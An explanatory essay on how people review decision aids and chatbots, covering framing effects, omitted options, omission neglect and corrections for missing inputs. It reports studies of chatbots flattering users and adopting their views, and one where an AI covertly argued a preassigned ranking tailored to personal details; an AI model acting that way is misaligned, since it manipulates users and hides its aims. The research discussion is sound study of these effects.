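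Seeing both wordings may make people less susceptible to framing. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which each person read a slightly modified disease problem in both wordings. The sure option attracted 71% when the wording was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with 50 in the 1981 study. About a fifth of the participants changed their choice between versions. The smaller gap may have other causes, because the participants were different people from the 1981 students and the figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question.

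### When a different answer is reasonable

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that the usual verdict on the disease problem, that people who change their answer are irrational, relies on the wrong kind of equivalence. Two descriptions are *logically* equivalent if the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other, as with "85% survive" and "15% die". They are *information* equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

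Sher and McKenzie set out the argument formally in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, as a short application of Bayes' rule. If a speaker is more likely to use a certain wording when some condition holds, hearing that wording makes the condition more probable. Suppose a doctor quotes the survival rate for 80% of the treatments that are better than usual and 40% of those that are worse, and the death rate for the rest. If half of all treatments are better than usual, a patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that this one is better at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%. A patient who hears a death rate should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. The two patients therefore have good reason to feel differently about the treatment, even though they heard the same statistic.

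People seem to choose their words in this way. In earlier experiments that McKenzie and colleagues recount, speakers were more likely to call a measuring cup "half empty" if it had been full before. Participants describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to cite its successes if they knew the team was strong. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same interpretation of minced beef labels, in which "25% fat" suggests that beef is usually less fatty.

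Listeners also discount the hint when they have reason to distrust it. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that framing consistently had less effect when speaker and listener were competitors. Telling participants that the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording only sometimes reduced the effect. That second result matters for decision aids because much software can't choose its wording. If a hospital system prints "risk of death" beside every patient's name, the phrase gives no information about a particular patient, but a doctor may still respond as if someone had chosen it as a warning.

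A chatbot's wording is harder to interpret. The chatbot learned from text by people who had reasons for their wording, so its own wording may carry some of the same hints. But it may also be repeating a phrase from the user's question, in which case the phrase reflects the user's own attitude.

The information carried by the wording does not clearly justify people's answers to the disease problem. Both programmes in each version have the same kind of wording, so a defender would have to explain why people should take "saved" as a hint that the *certain* option is better. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues concede that nobody has established this. They instead defend the answers by arguing that people may have no settled preference between the options. Someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20 makes no error by refusing it at $15 one day and buying it at $15 the next. Similarly, a person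 can care about both saving some lives for certain and giving everyone a chance, without having decided which matters more.

Many participants see nothing wrong with their inconsistency. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Frisch that asked people who had changed their answer between two versions of the disease problem whether they should have treated the versions alike. In one experiment 69% agreed that they should have, and in another only 47% did.

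A reviewer who changes her answer when the question is reworded is making a mistake if the facts are the same, the wording carries no information about the case, and she already knows how much each outcome matters to her. The change is reasonable if a knowledgeable person chose the wording for a reason, though she would do better to ask what the reason was. If her answer changes because she has not decided which outcome matters more, neither answer is wrong, but the aid cannot decide that for her by recalculating.

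### Restating the decision

Restating a decision can expose a bad choice. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Combined, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so both outcomes are $10 better at the same odds. But 73% of people chose the popular pair, and only 3% chose the better one. When another 86 people saw the same pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

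The point of comparison can mislead in a similar way. In the same article, 68% of people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so to save $5 on a $125 calculator. An aid that reports these savings as 33% and 4% encourages this inconsistency. A user can avoid it by restating each decision as "a 20-minute drive for $5."

The restatement has to start from the decision, because restating what the aid did may not be enough. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to find shortcomings in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. Before criticising each analysis, they had to describe its methods in their own words. They still missed many serious flaws, and there were some flaws that none of them found. A second survey presented the AI's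 explanation as a series of separate steps. People in that survey wrote fuller descriptions, but these often followed the AI's outline. Someone who restates a method in the order the aid gave it is unlikely to ask whether the method answers the right question.

### Naming the goal

At the hospital whose software ranked patients by cost, nobody could see that the score served the programme poorly until someone asked what it measured. Even an aid that accurately measures one consideration can change the goal, because people may focus on that consideration at the expense of others for which they have no figure.

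In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public play officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans. A judge deciding on release has to consider the defendant's liberty as well as the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and a lending official has to consider how much good the loan would do. Green and Chen separated how seeing a computer's risk estimate changed people's own estimates of risk from how it changed the weight they gave to risk in deciding.

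The weight participants gave to risk changed in both settings. Those who saw risk assessments in the trial setting became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, participants became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions. The participants were not judges or lending officials, who have training and established habits, so the effects may differ in size among those professionals. But the experiment gives a reason to ask about the goal even when the decision aid's estimate is right.

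People are not very good at naming their own goals. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to write down their goals for an important decision, then to mark every goal that applied on a longer list. People had omitted nearly half of the goals they later marked, and they rated the omitted goals almost as important as the ones they had thought of. The study did not involve a decision aid. Marking a goal is easier than thinking of it, and some people may have marked goals that would not have affected their choice, but the importance ratings suggest that this does not explain the whole gap.

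The same researchers looked for remedies in a 2010 follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*. People listed more goals when the researchers gave them categories to think about, or warned them that they had left out important goals and challenged them to find more. A reviewer could do something similar by asking who else the decision affects and what each of them would want from it. For the man with the worn knee, the list might then include the weeks his wife would have to drive him to work.

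### Listing the options that are missing

Both versions of the disease problem leave out the options of waiting for better evidence and combining the programmes. Limiting the options this way is only a convention in a questionnaire, but a decision aid can do the same without any notice to the user.

In one analysis from Virk and Liu's first survey, the AI had to find the levels of advertising, price and other factors, "within reasonable ranges", that would maximise sales. It interpreted this as the ranges in the company's past data, so its analysis excluded spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Virk and Liu regard higher spending as an obvious strategy that anyone could think of without technical knowledge. All ten participants missed the restriction.

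Participants had reasons to check the AI's work. A highlighted note with each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Misplaced confidence in the AI is therefore an unlikely explanation. A restricted search may be hard to notice because every number in the result looks sensible and the better plan isn't shown.

With only ten people, a result of zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 28%. The AI's choice was defensible, since a model fitted to 27 weeks of data is a poor guide to spending levels that never occurred in them. But whether to trust the model beyond its data was a decision for the business, and nobody noticed that the AI had made it.

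Virk and Liu then tried two layout changes with 18 new participants, using new AI responses to the same eight tasks. Each participant saw half of the analyses as separate steps, and the other half as steps with two alternatives beside each one. The separate steps clearly helped people notice one fairly obvious flaw, in which the AI had to examine prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it in this layout, compared with five of ten in the first survey. With the alternatives added, only four of nine noticed it.

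On four other tasks, including the search for the best spending levels, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. The flaws they found had little to do with the alternatives, which were often other statistical techniques that participants could not judge. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder, but they treat this as early evidence from a small sample. Alternatives in the user's own terms, such as "double the advertising budget for a month" or "change nothing until the holiday figures arrive", might work better, but nobody tested that.

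A reviewer can avoid being limited to the aid's options by listing her own before she reads the recommendation, though software often shows its suggestion first, as a flight planner may do for a pilot. "Do nothing" and "wait" belong on her list even when they look unattractive, because the other options can only be judged against them. A deadline also frames the question, because it removes waiting as an option.

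### Reversing gains and losses

Language models also respond to wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and education, and consumer rights. Each scenario gave a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, described either as a gain ("80% chance of success") or as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain".

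The wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%. Of these changes, 98.1% moved into or out of "uncertain", and only 42 were reversals between yes and no. In 1,301 cases a model was uncertain under the gain wording and answered no under the loss wording. In another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. So in about 92% of the changes, the model gave more discouraging advice when the question mentioned failure. A person who checks only for a reversal will miss nearly all of these changes. They can matter a good deal, because someone who hears "uncertain" may investigate further, while someone who hears "no" may drop the idea.

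The effect varied between models, from 21.6% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Random variation explained only part of it. In a further test on three models, asking the same question twice in the same words produced different recommendations 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for opposite wordings.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. A user who writes about the chance of failure may be worried about failure, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that a change can be justified when the question leaves the user's preferences open, as most of their scenarios did. They also point out that advice can be consistent and still be bad.

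When the question stated both probabilities, the 80% and the 20%, opposite wordings changed the recommendation only 6.7% of the time, about as often as asking the same question twice did. Instructing the model to look past the wording helped less, leaving the rate at 22.8%. Giving both descriptions also worked on people in a 1995 study by Kühberger, which McKenzie and colleagues describe. When he had the sure option in the disease problem mention the 400 people who would not be saved as well as the 200 who would, the effect of the wording disappeared. The fourth step should therefore put both descriptions side by side instead of replacing one with the other.

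A description can also slant a number by leaving information out. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. Restating "full protection" as "no infections" would not reveal that the vaccine only halves the overall risk. To see that, the reader has to ask for the overall risk with and without the vaccine.

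Verbal frames are even harder to neutralise than numerical ones. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to emphasise different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. Language models had to pick one of two options and could not answer "uncertain". Their choice flipped in 28.6% of cases on average, and simple changes to the prompt did not solve the problem.

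That average overstates the effect of framing. Paraphrases that were not meant to slant anything flipped about 18% of the same three small models' choices. Vivid wording flipped no more than a paraphrase did, while emphasis on values flipped roughly twice as many. The researchers also slanted each version towards the option the model had first rejected, which ordinary users would not do systematically. The rewrites may not all have kept the facts the same, either. One turned "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a human moderator might reasonably treat those as different posts.

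### Asking the aid again

Asking again is useful only if the second question drops the first one's frame, because chatbots tend to accept the user's version of the problem. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery in language models by Cheng and colleagues, found that models accepted the assumptions in requests for advice more often than human respondents did. A 2026 paper by Cheng and others also found more flattery in models than in people. But Maier, Wong and colleagues object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) that the human replies in that paper came mostly from Reddit, where people are inclined to argue.

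In a closer comparison by Maier and colleagues, participants who had entered a lottery for £97 had to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The chatbot affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%. The chatbot openly challenged the person in 0% of conversations and the human advisers in 3%.

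When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, whether it was answering as a participant or as an adviser. In conversation, when it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the user's point of view.

A person who wants an independent second answer should start a new conversation and leave out their own preference, unless the advice ought to take it into account. They should also ask each version more than once, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, repeating a question unchanged would produce about a fifth as many disagreements as rewording it, so a single disagreement between two wordings is more likely to come from the wording than from chance.

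Getting the same answer to a reworded question is weaker evidence of good framing than it seems. The hospital's cost score would have been the same however a doctor phrased the question, because the faulty goal was built into the software. Rewording the question tests only the effect of the wording, so the earlier steps are still needed to check the goal and the options.

### Whether people notice the influence

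*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found no sign that people trusted an aid less when its framing was swaying them, though it would help if they did. In the experiment, 240 people with some investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the evidence supported more than one ranking. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, but presented it as its own judgement.

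The AI tailored its arguments for half of the participants. Each reply to them had to mention a personal detail, such as their job, age or income, and their strongest value helped determine which criterion the AI stressed first. Someone who valued security might read "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip." The evidence, the order of the argument and the method of assigning a ranking were the same for everyone.

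Tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings closer to the AI's. It did not detectably change how people rated the AI's correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence or answer quality. Participants reported feeling more influenced, so they had noticed something, but the tailoring still worked. A reviewer who considers only whether the aid seems reliable would therefore get no warning of the tailoring.

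The shift was not necessarily for the worse, since there was no correct ranking. It was also narrower than the headline figure suggests, because tailoring made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company. No real money depended on the answers.

In the donation experiment, where money did depend on the answers, advice had no detectable effect on behaviour. People gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, although they had rated the chatbot as far more rational and convincing than the human advisers. Only five people in the two advice groups moved more than £50 from their original plan. The result does not rule out an effect. Judging from the reported test, chatbot advice could plausibly have done anything from lowering donations by about £10, a third of the average, to raising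 them by about £1, compared with no advice.

The two experiments are compatible. Rahman's AI had a position to defend and could use information about the listener to defend it, and the listener was comparing three unfamiliar companies. The donors were deciding how to split money between themselves and a charity, a choice most people probably already have some view on, and their adviser had no assigned position and mostly agreed with them. Advice of that kind doesn't change a person's original frame, so one would expect donations to stay steady whether or not the frame was a good one.

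## Noticing information the system was not given

The aid may lack a fact that would change its answer, even when the question is well put. The reviewer then has to think of the missing fact herself, and she may not sense that anything is missing. Psychologists have studied both difficulties, usually by removing part of a description and testing whether readers take the omission into account.

### The car that would not start

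To estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to count, such as a reactor meltdown, engineers use fault trees, which divide a failure into causes and each cause into more specific ones. If they forget a branch, the plant looks safer than it is. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, which tested whether people notice missing branches.

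In one study, college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six branches and a seventh category, "all other problems", and students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed, so the causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems". All the students read in their instructions that the listed causes probably did not cover every possibility.

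| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Shortened tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed a total of 46.8% of failures to the last four rows. Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there and assigned most of the difference to the causes they could see. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7% under "all other problems", when 61.1% would have matched the full-tree group's answers.

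The students put back only part of the missing share. The three removed branches had accounted for 39.0 points, and "all other problems" rose by 6.2, or 16% of the amount removed. In the third group, the increase was 28%of the amount removed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics given the shortened tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but they would have had to assign 44.1% to match the answers of mechanics given the full tree. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the experts were almost as insensitive to the omission as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, since they accounted for 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students with the same tree, though they still missed more than half. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

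In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. If the same holds for decision aids, a plan will look safer when the aid lists three of its risks than when it lists six.

The students might have had a good reason for their answers, because if an expert drew the tree, any cause left off it is probably rare. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. They varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain, but these accounted for none of the underestimate. The main problem was availability, meaning that people did not think of causes absent from the page. Ambiguity added to the underestimate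 when a cause could fit more than one branch. For instance, someone who thinks of a corroded cable may count it under "battery" when it belongs on a branch that was removed.

This finding affects the choice of remedy. A warning that designers make mistakes might be enough if people were relying on the designer's expertise, but if the missing causes never occur to them, they need help thinking of them. An aid that has given good advice for years may earn more trust than a diagram on paper, though, so its credibility could matter more.

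### Numbers that a computer held back

The fault-tree experiment had no correct answer beyond what other people had said. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) devised a task that did have one. Enke used it to study selection neglect, which is judging from the information shown without allowing for how it was selected.

A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the six, starting with those on the same side of 100 as the guess. If the guess was "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added lower ones only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

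In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 520 / 4 = 130. Their median answer was 120. A comparison group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110.

Enke classified 224 people across three versions of the task. About a third adjusted roughly correctly for the hidden numbers, and 51 (23%) ignored them completely or almost completely. Most of the others were inconsistent from round to round, but on average they also adjusted too little.

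Many people seem not to have thought about the hidden numbers at all. They ignored them even when the computer chose at random which ones to hide, so the selection rule was not the main obstacle. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, because almost 80% of answers were correct when Enke asked what ten numbers would average if all of them were above 100, or all below.

Two of Enke's variations are useful to anyone reviewing an aid's output. In one, he made the visible numbers harder to average, using values such as 104, 128 and 148 instead of a repeated 130. People neglected the hidden numbers more, even though these were just as easy to work out as before. A reviewer following an aid's calculation may likewise have less attention left for what it omits. In the other, he reminded people to pay attention to the numbers the computer was not showing. On a scale where 0 means the right allowance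 for the hidden numbers and 1 means no allowance, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

Feedback had no such effect. Some participants first completed six practice tasks and learned the true average after each, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. The feedback showed how far off they were but not why. In an earlier series of experiments, Enke let people see the estimates of two others who had received the same information, and most kept their own answer even when the others disagreed.

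### Feeling adequately informed

People with half the information do not necessarily feel less informed. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

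The one-sided readers rated their information as adequate just as often as the control group did (a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.02), and they felt equally competent to decide. But their recommendations depended heavily on what they had read. In the control group 55% favoured merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against. One-sided readers were also more confident, at 71 out of 100 against 65, which makes sense because everything they had read supported the same side.

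Participants did not think they knew everything about the school. When Gehlbach and colleagues asked to what extent they still had questions about it, average answers were around the middle of the scale in every group, including those who had read all seven points. A reviewer's sense of having unanswered questions is therefore a poor guide to how much information she is missing.

Half of the one-sided readers then read the other side's arguments. About a third of them changed their recommendation, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. The researchers had expected people to hold on to their first opinion more firmly. Most readers probably cared little about the fate of a hypothetical school, so minds may be harder to change on other subjects. Reynolds (2024), in *Lack of information doesn’t discourage confident decisions*, quotes the researchers' advice that "perhaps there is wisdom in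 assuming that some relevant information is missing."

Consumer researchers call a similar tendency *omission neglect*. Frank Kardes, David Sanbonmatsu and their colleagues found that people form strong opinions of a product from a short description and give too little weight to qualities it leaves out. People notice more of these omissions when they compare two products side by side, because they can see that a quality listed for one is not listed for the other.

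Nobody in these experiments on fault trees, hidden numbers, schools or products used a decision aid. The computer in Enke's experiment selected information but recommended nothing. A recommendation might make people less likely to look for missing information because it already looks like a conclusion, or more likely to look if they know that software works from a fixed set of inputs.

### Searching for a missing input

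If the main problem is that missing facts do not come to mind, a reviewer needs ways to think of them. Suppose a bakery's software recommends baking 78 loaves for Saturday. The baker could search for missing inputs in four steps.

1. Before looking at the recommendation, write down everything that could affect Saturday's sales.
2. Compare this with the software's input list, which is a plain statement of the variables it uses. Here they are the date, the weather forecast and past sales.
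3. Go through fixed headings: people, time, place, recent change, and who is absent from the data.
4. Imagine that it is Saturday evening and the plan has failed, and ask why.

The prompt "people" may remind the baker that a café that usually buys twenty loaves is closed for a holiday. "Time" might lead her to check whether the sales figures include last December, and "place" might remind her of the roadworks outside the shop. She might also think of a recent change, such as a supermarket that opened across the street on Monday.

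The last heading is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the bakery made 80 loaves on each of the past four Saturdays, and customers wanted 70, 80, 100 and 110. The till recorded sales of 70, 80, 80 and 80, which average 77.5, so the software recommends 78. Customers wanted 90 on average, but the till did not record those who arrived after the bread ran out. More sales records of the same kind would not correct the underestimate.

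The evidence for these steps is uneven. The fault trees showed that people rarely think beyond a list someone else has given them, which is a reason to write one's own list first. *Debiasing omission neglect*, a 2006 paper by Kardes and others, provides more direct support. It found that people formed more moderate opinions of a product if they considered their own criteria before reading its description. But the baker's first list will probably be incomplete, as people's lists of their own goals were in the experiments by Bond, Carlson and Keeney.

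Comparing two lists replaces a vague question (is anything missing?) with specific ones (do the software's inputs include the roadworks?). The closest test of this step used language models, which found more omissions in clinical notes when they worked this way. It is not known whether people benefit as much. The step also requires a list of the software's inputs, which many vendors do not publish. Chatbot users can at least reread their own messages to see which facts about the case they supplied.

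There is better evidence for using headings, although not for these five in particular. Bond and his colleagues found that people listed more goals when given categories to think about, and Enke's reminder about hidden numbers was much like asking who is absent from the data. Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts had overlooked a way a disaster could happen, and some fit the headings well. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems because of poor training and control-room design. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. These examples show that experts do forget people and places, but it is easy to find a heading that fits a failure after it has happened.

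The fourth step is a version of the *premortem*, a planning exercise in which a team assumes its project has failed and explains why. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave longer explanations of an event when asked to treat it as certain than when it was only possible. That supports telling the baker the plan *has* failed instead of asking whether it might. A longer explanation may still miss the real cause, and the experiment did not involve checking a recommendation.

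The four steps have not been tested together. One drawback is that a determined searcher can always think of another factor, and most will make no difference. For each one, the baker can ask whether any plausible answer would change the number of loaves she bakes, and cross it off if none would.

### What language models overlook

A reviewer might instead ask a second AI to look for what is missing. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for this on clinical notes, and they did little better than guessing, even though each checker had a transcript of the consultation that contained the missing fact. The researchers argue that a model can look up an added or altered statement in the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to examine.

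Several remedies did little. Asking the checker eight times and combining its answers barely helped, and neither did having it give a score instead of a yes or no. Software that automatically rewrote the instructions produced no lasting gain. The instructions for one checker already in use said that omissions were not errors, but deleting that line didn't improve the results. Telling the checker to report omissions raised the share it detected from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the checker also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

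A larger gain came from changing the task. The model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each of them. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways, once as a series of separate requests to the model and once as a single long prompt. The d′ values here follow from their detection and false-alarm rates:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | d′ |
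|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| List, then check, in separate requests | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| List, then check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The two list-based methods are about equally good at telling notes with omissions from complete ones. The single prompt catches more omissions mainly because it flags notes more readily. If 100 notes in every 1,000 had an omission, the separate requests would find about 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 complete notes. The single prompt would find 37 and wrongly flag 56, so both methods would miss most omissions.

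The quality of the list matters too. A cruder version of the method listed about 62 facts for each consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note records everything a patient says. A person would have the same problem if she objected every time the aid did not use a factor on her own list.

These methods can find a fact only if it is in the transcript. Comparing the note with the transcript will not reveal an allergy the patient never mentioned. The methods also failed when the fact remained elsewhere in the note, for example when a doctor's conclusion referred to an examination finding that the note no longer recorded.

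A model may also leave out a danger described in its input because the user asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest compressing the lung. When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in anywhere from 8% of cases (GPT-4o, from 2024) to 53% (Claude Haiku 4.5). When told to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the dangerous finding.

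That last result shows only that the model followed instructions, but asking for a detailed work-up is not an instruction to ignore a collapsing lung. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous. In a wider set of tests, one flagship model reliably reported dangers whatever the task. People also overlook things they were not asked about. Shin cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

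In a test with 24 scenarios, a separate model with an open-ended brief restored every finding the first model had left out. A user can do something similar by entering the same case in a new conversation and asking what else in it is dangerous. As with the clinical notes, this works only for facts that are in the input.

### Systems that ask for more

When a needed fact is missing from the input, the best an aid can do is say so or ask for it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models from 2026 answered the shortened versions, and two clinicians independently judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written each one. The stricter clinician found that 52% of the replies acknowledged the gap, asked about it or were otherwise suitably cautious, and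 that the rest were too confident. The other put the cautious share at 70%.

Afrasyab also had the four models grade the replies, and they rated 66% to 84% as suitably cautious. An AI judge may therefore approve an answer that a careful doctor would call premature. This is a reason not to rely on one AI to confirm that another had enough information.

The deletions were crude, and 24 of the 33 different messages behind the sample broke off mid-word, which should have made the gap obvious. Fourteen could still be answered without the missing half, and seven asked for help with rewriting or paperwork, where medical caution was irrelevant. When Afrasyab, who is a physician, excluded such cases, 28 replies remained, and the stricter clinician judged 46% of them suitably cautious. Bad test items therefore do not fully explain the low scores.

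People often leave out information that a chatbot needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever source they liked. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message left out some of the relevant information.

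These users had the whole scenario in front of them but did not know which facts mattered, which a doctor would find out by asking questions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, cites earlier findings that language models are poor at asking for details when they have only partial information. Incomplete messages were one cause of the poor results, and users' failure to act on the models' correct suggestions was another.

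Developers can build a system that asks for missing information. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of physicians. Fortune (2025) reported that an early version could ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, as could the doctors it was compared with. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the newer version correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

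This is the strongest evidence that a machine can work out what it has not been told, since a system that asked for the wrong things would rarely reach the right diagnosis. The physicians could ask questions too, so the opportunity to ask does not by itself explain the gap. It is unclear from the headline scores whether the system asked better questions or drew better conclusions from the answers, and specialists would normally handle cases as hard as the first set. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients, and that a hospital study is planned. In a simulated case, the system receives an answer whenever it asks the right question, but a real patient may have forgotten the answer or may not realise that her herbal tablets count as medicine.

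## Correcting a recommendation for a missing input

A reviewer who finds a fact the aid did not use has to decide how far to move from its recommendation. Suppose a bakery's software forecasts sales of 100 loaves for a Saturday in June, and the baker knows there will be a street festival outside. She thinks a festival adds 40 sales, so she might bake 140 loaves. That would be slightly too many, because the forecast already includes a small allowance for festivals.

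### The size of the correction

Suppose the outcome Y follows the rule

Y = a + bX + cZ,

plus random variation that averages zero. As before, X is what the aid sees and Z is what it does not; a, b and c are fixed numbers. The aid's best forecast replaces Z with its average among past cases with the same X:

E[Y | X] = a + bX + c × E[Z | X].

Someone who sees both facts should predict a + bX + cZ. Subtracting the aid's forecast from this gives the correction she should add:

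c × (Z − E[Z | X]).

This is the effect of the part of Z that X does not already predict.

For the baker, Z is 1 if there is a festival and 0 if there is not, and c is 40. Suppose there was a festival on 10% of the past days that looked like this one to the software. The forecast of 100 then includes 40 × 0.1 = 4 loaves for the chance of a festival. If there is a festival, the correction is 40 × (1 − 0.1) = +36, so she should expect to sell 136 loaves. If there is not, the correction is 40 × (0 − 0.1) = −4, so she should expect to sell 96. Knowing that there is no festival is also private information, though it changes the forecast much less.

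The correction should be smaller if the aid has indirect evidence of the missing fact. Suppose the software also uses bookings at nearby hotels, and 80% of past days with this many bookings had a festival. The forecast already includes 32 of the 40 extra loaves, so a festival justifies adding only 8. A baker who saw no mention of festivals on the input list might add all 40. News that the festival had been cancelled would justify subtracting 32.

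The share E[Z | X] must be calculated from the data the aid learned from. If the software learned from data from years before the festival existed, its forecast includes nothing for festivals, so the baker should add the full 40. The formula also assumes that a festival adds the same number of sales regardless of the other facts. If rain halves the effect, c is 20 on a wet day.

When effects are not additive, the reviewer can compare averages directly. In the invented pneumonia example, the correction for an asthmatic patient who will be at home is 30% minus 6.25%, or nearly 24 percentage points.

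### Whether the correction changes the decision

The baker may not need to know that a festival adds 40 sales. Suppose she can bake 120 loaves alone and would call in an assistant if she expected to sell more. The forecast is 20 below that threshold, so the festival changes her decision only if 0.9 × c is more than 20, that is, if it adds more than about 22 sales. If she is confident that it adds at least 30, she can call the assistant without working out the exact figure.

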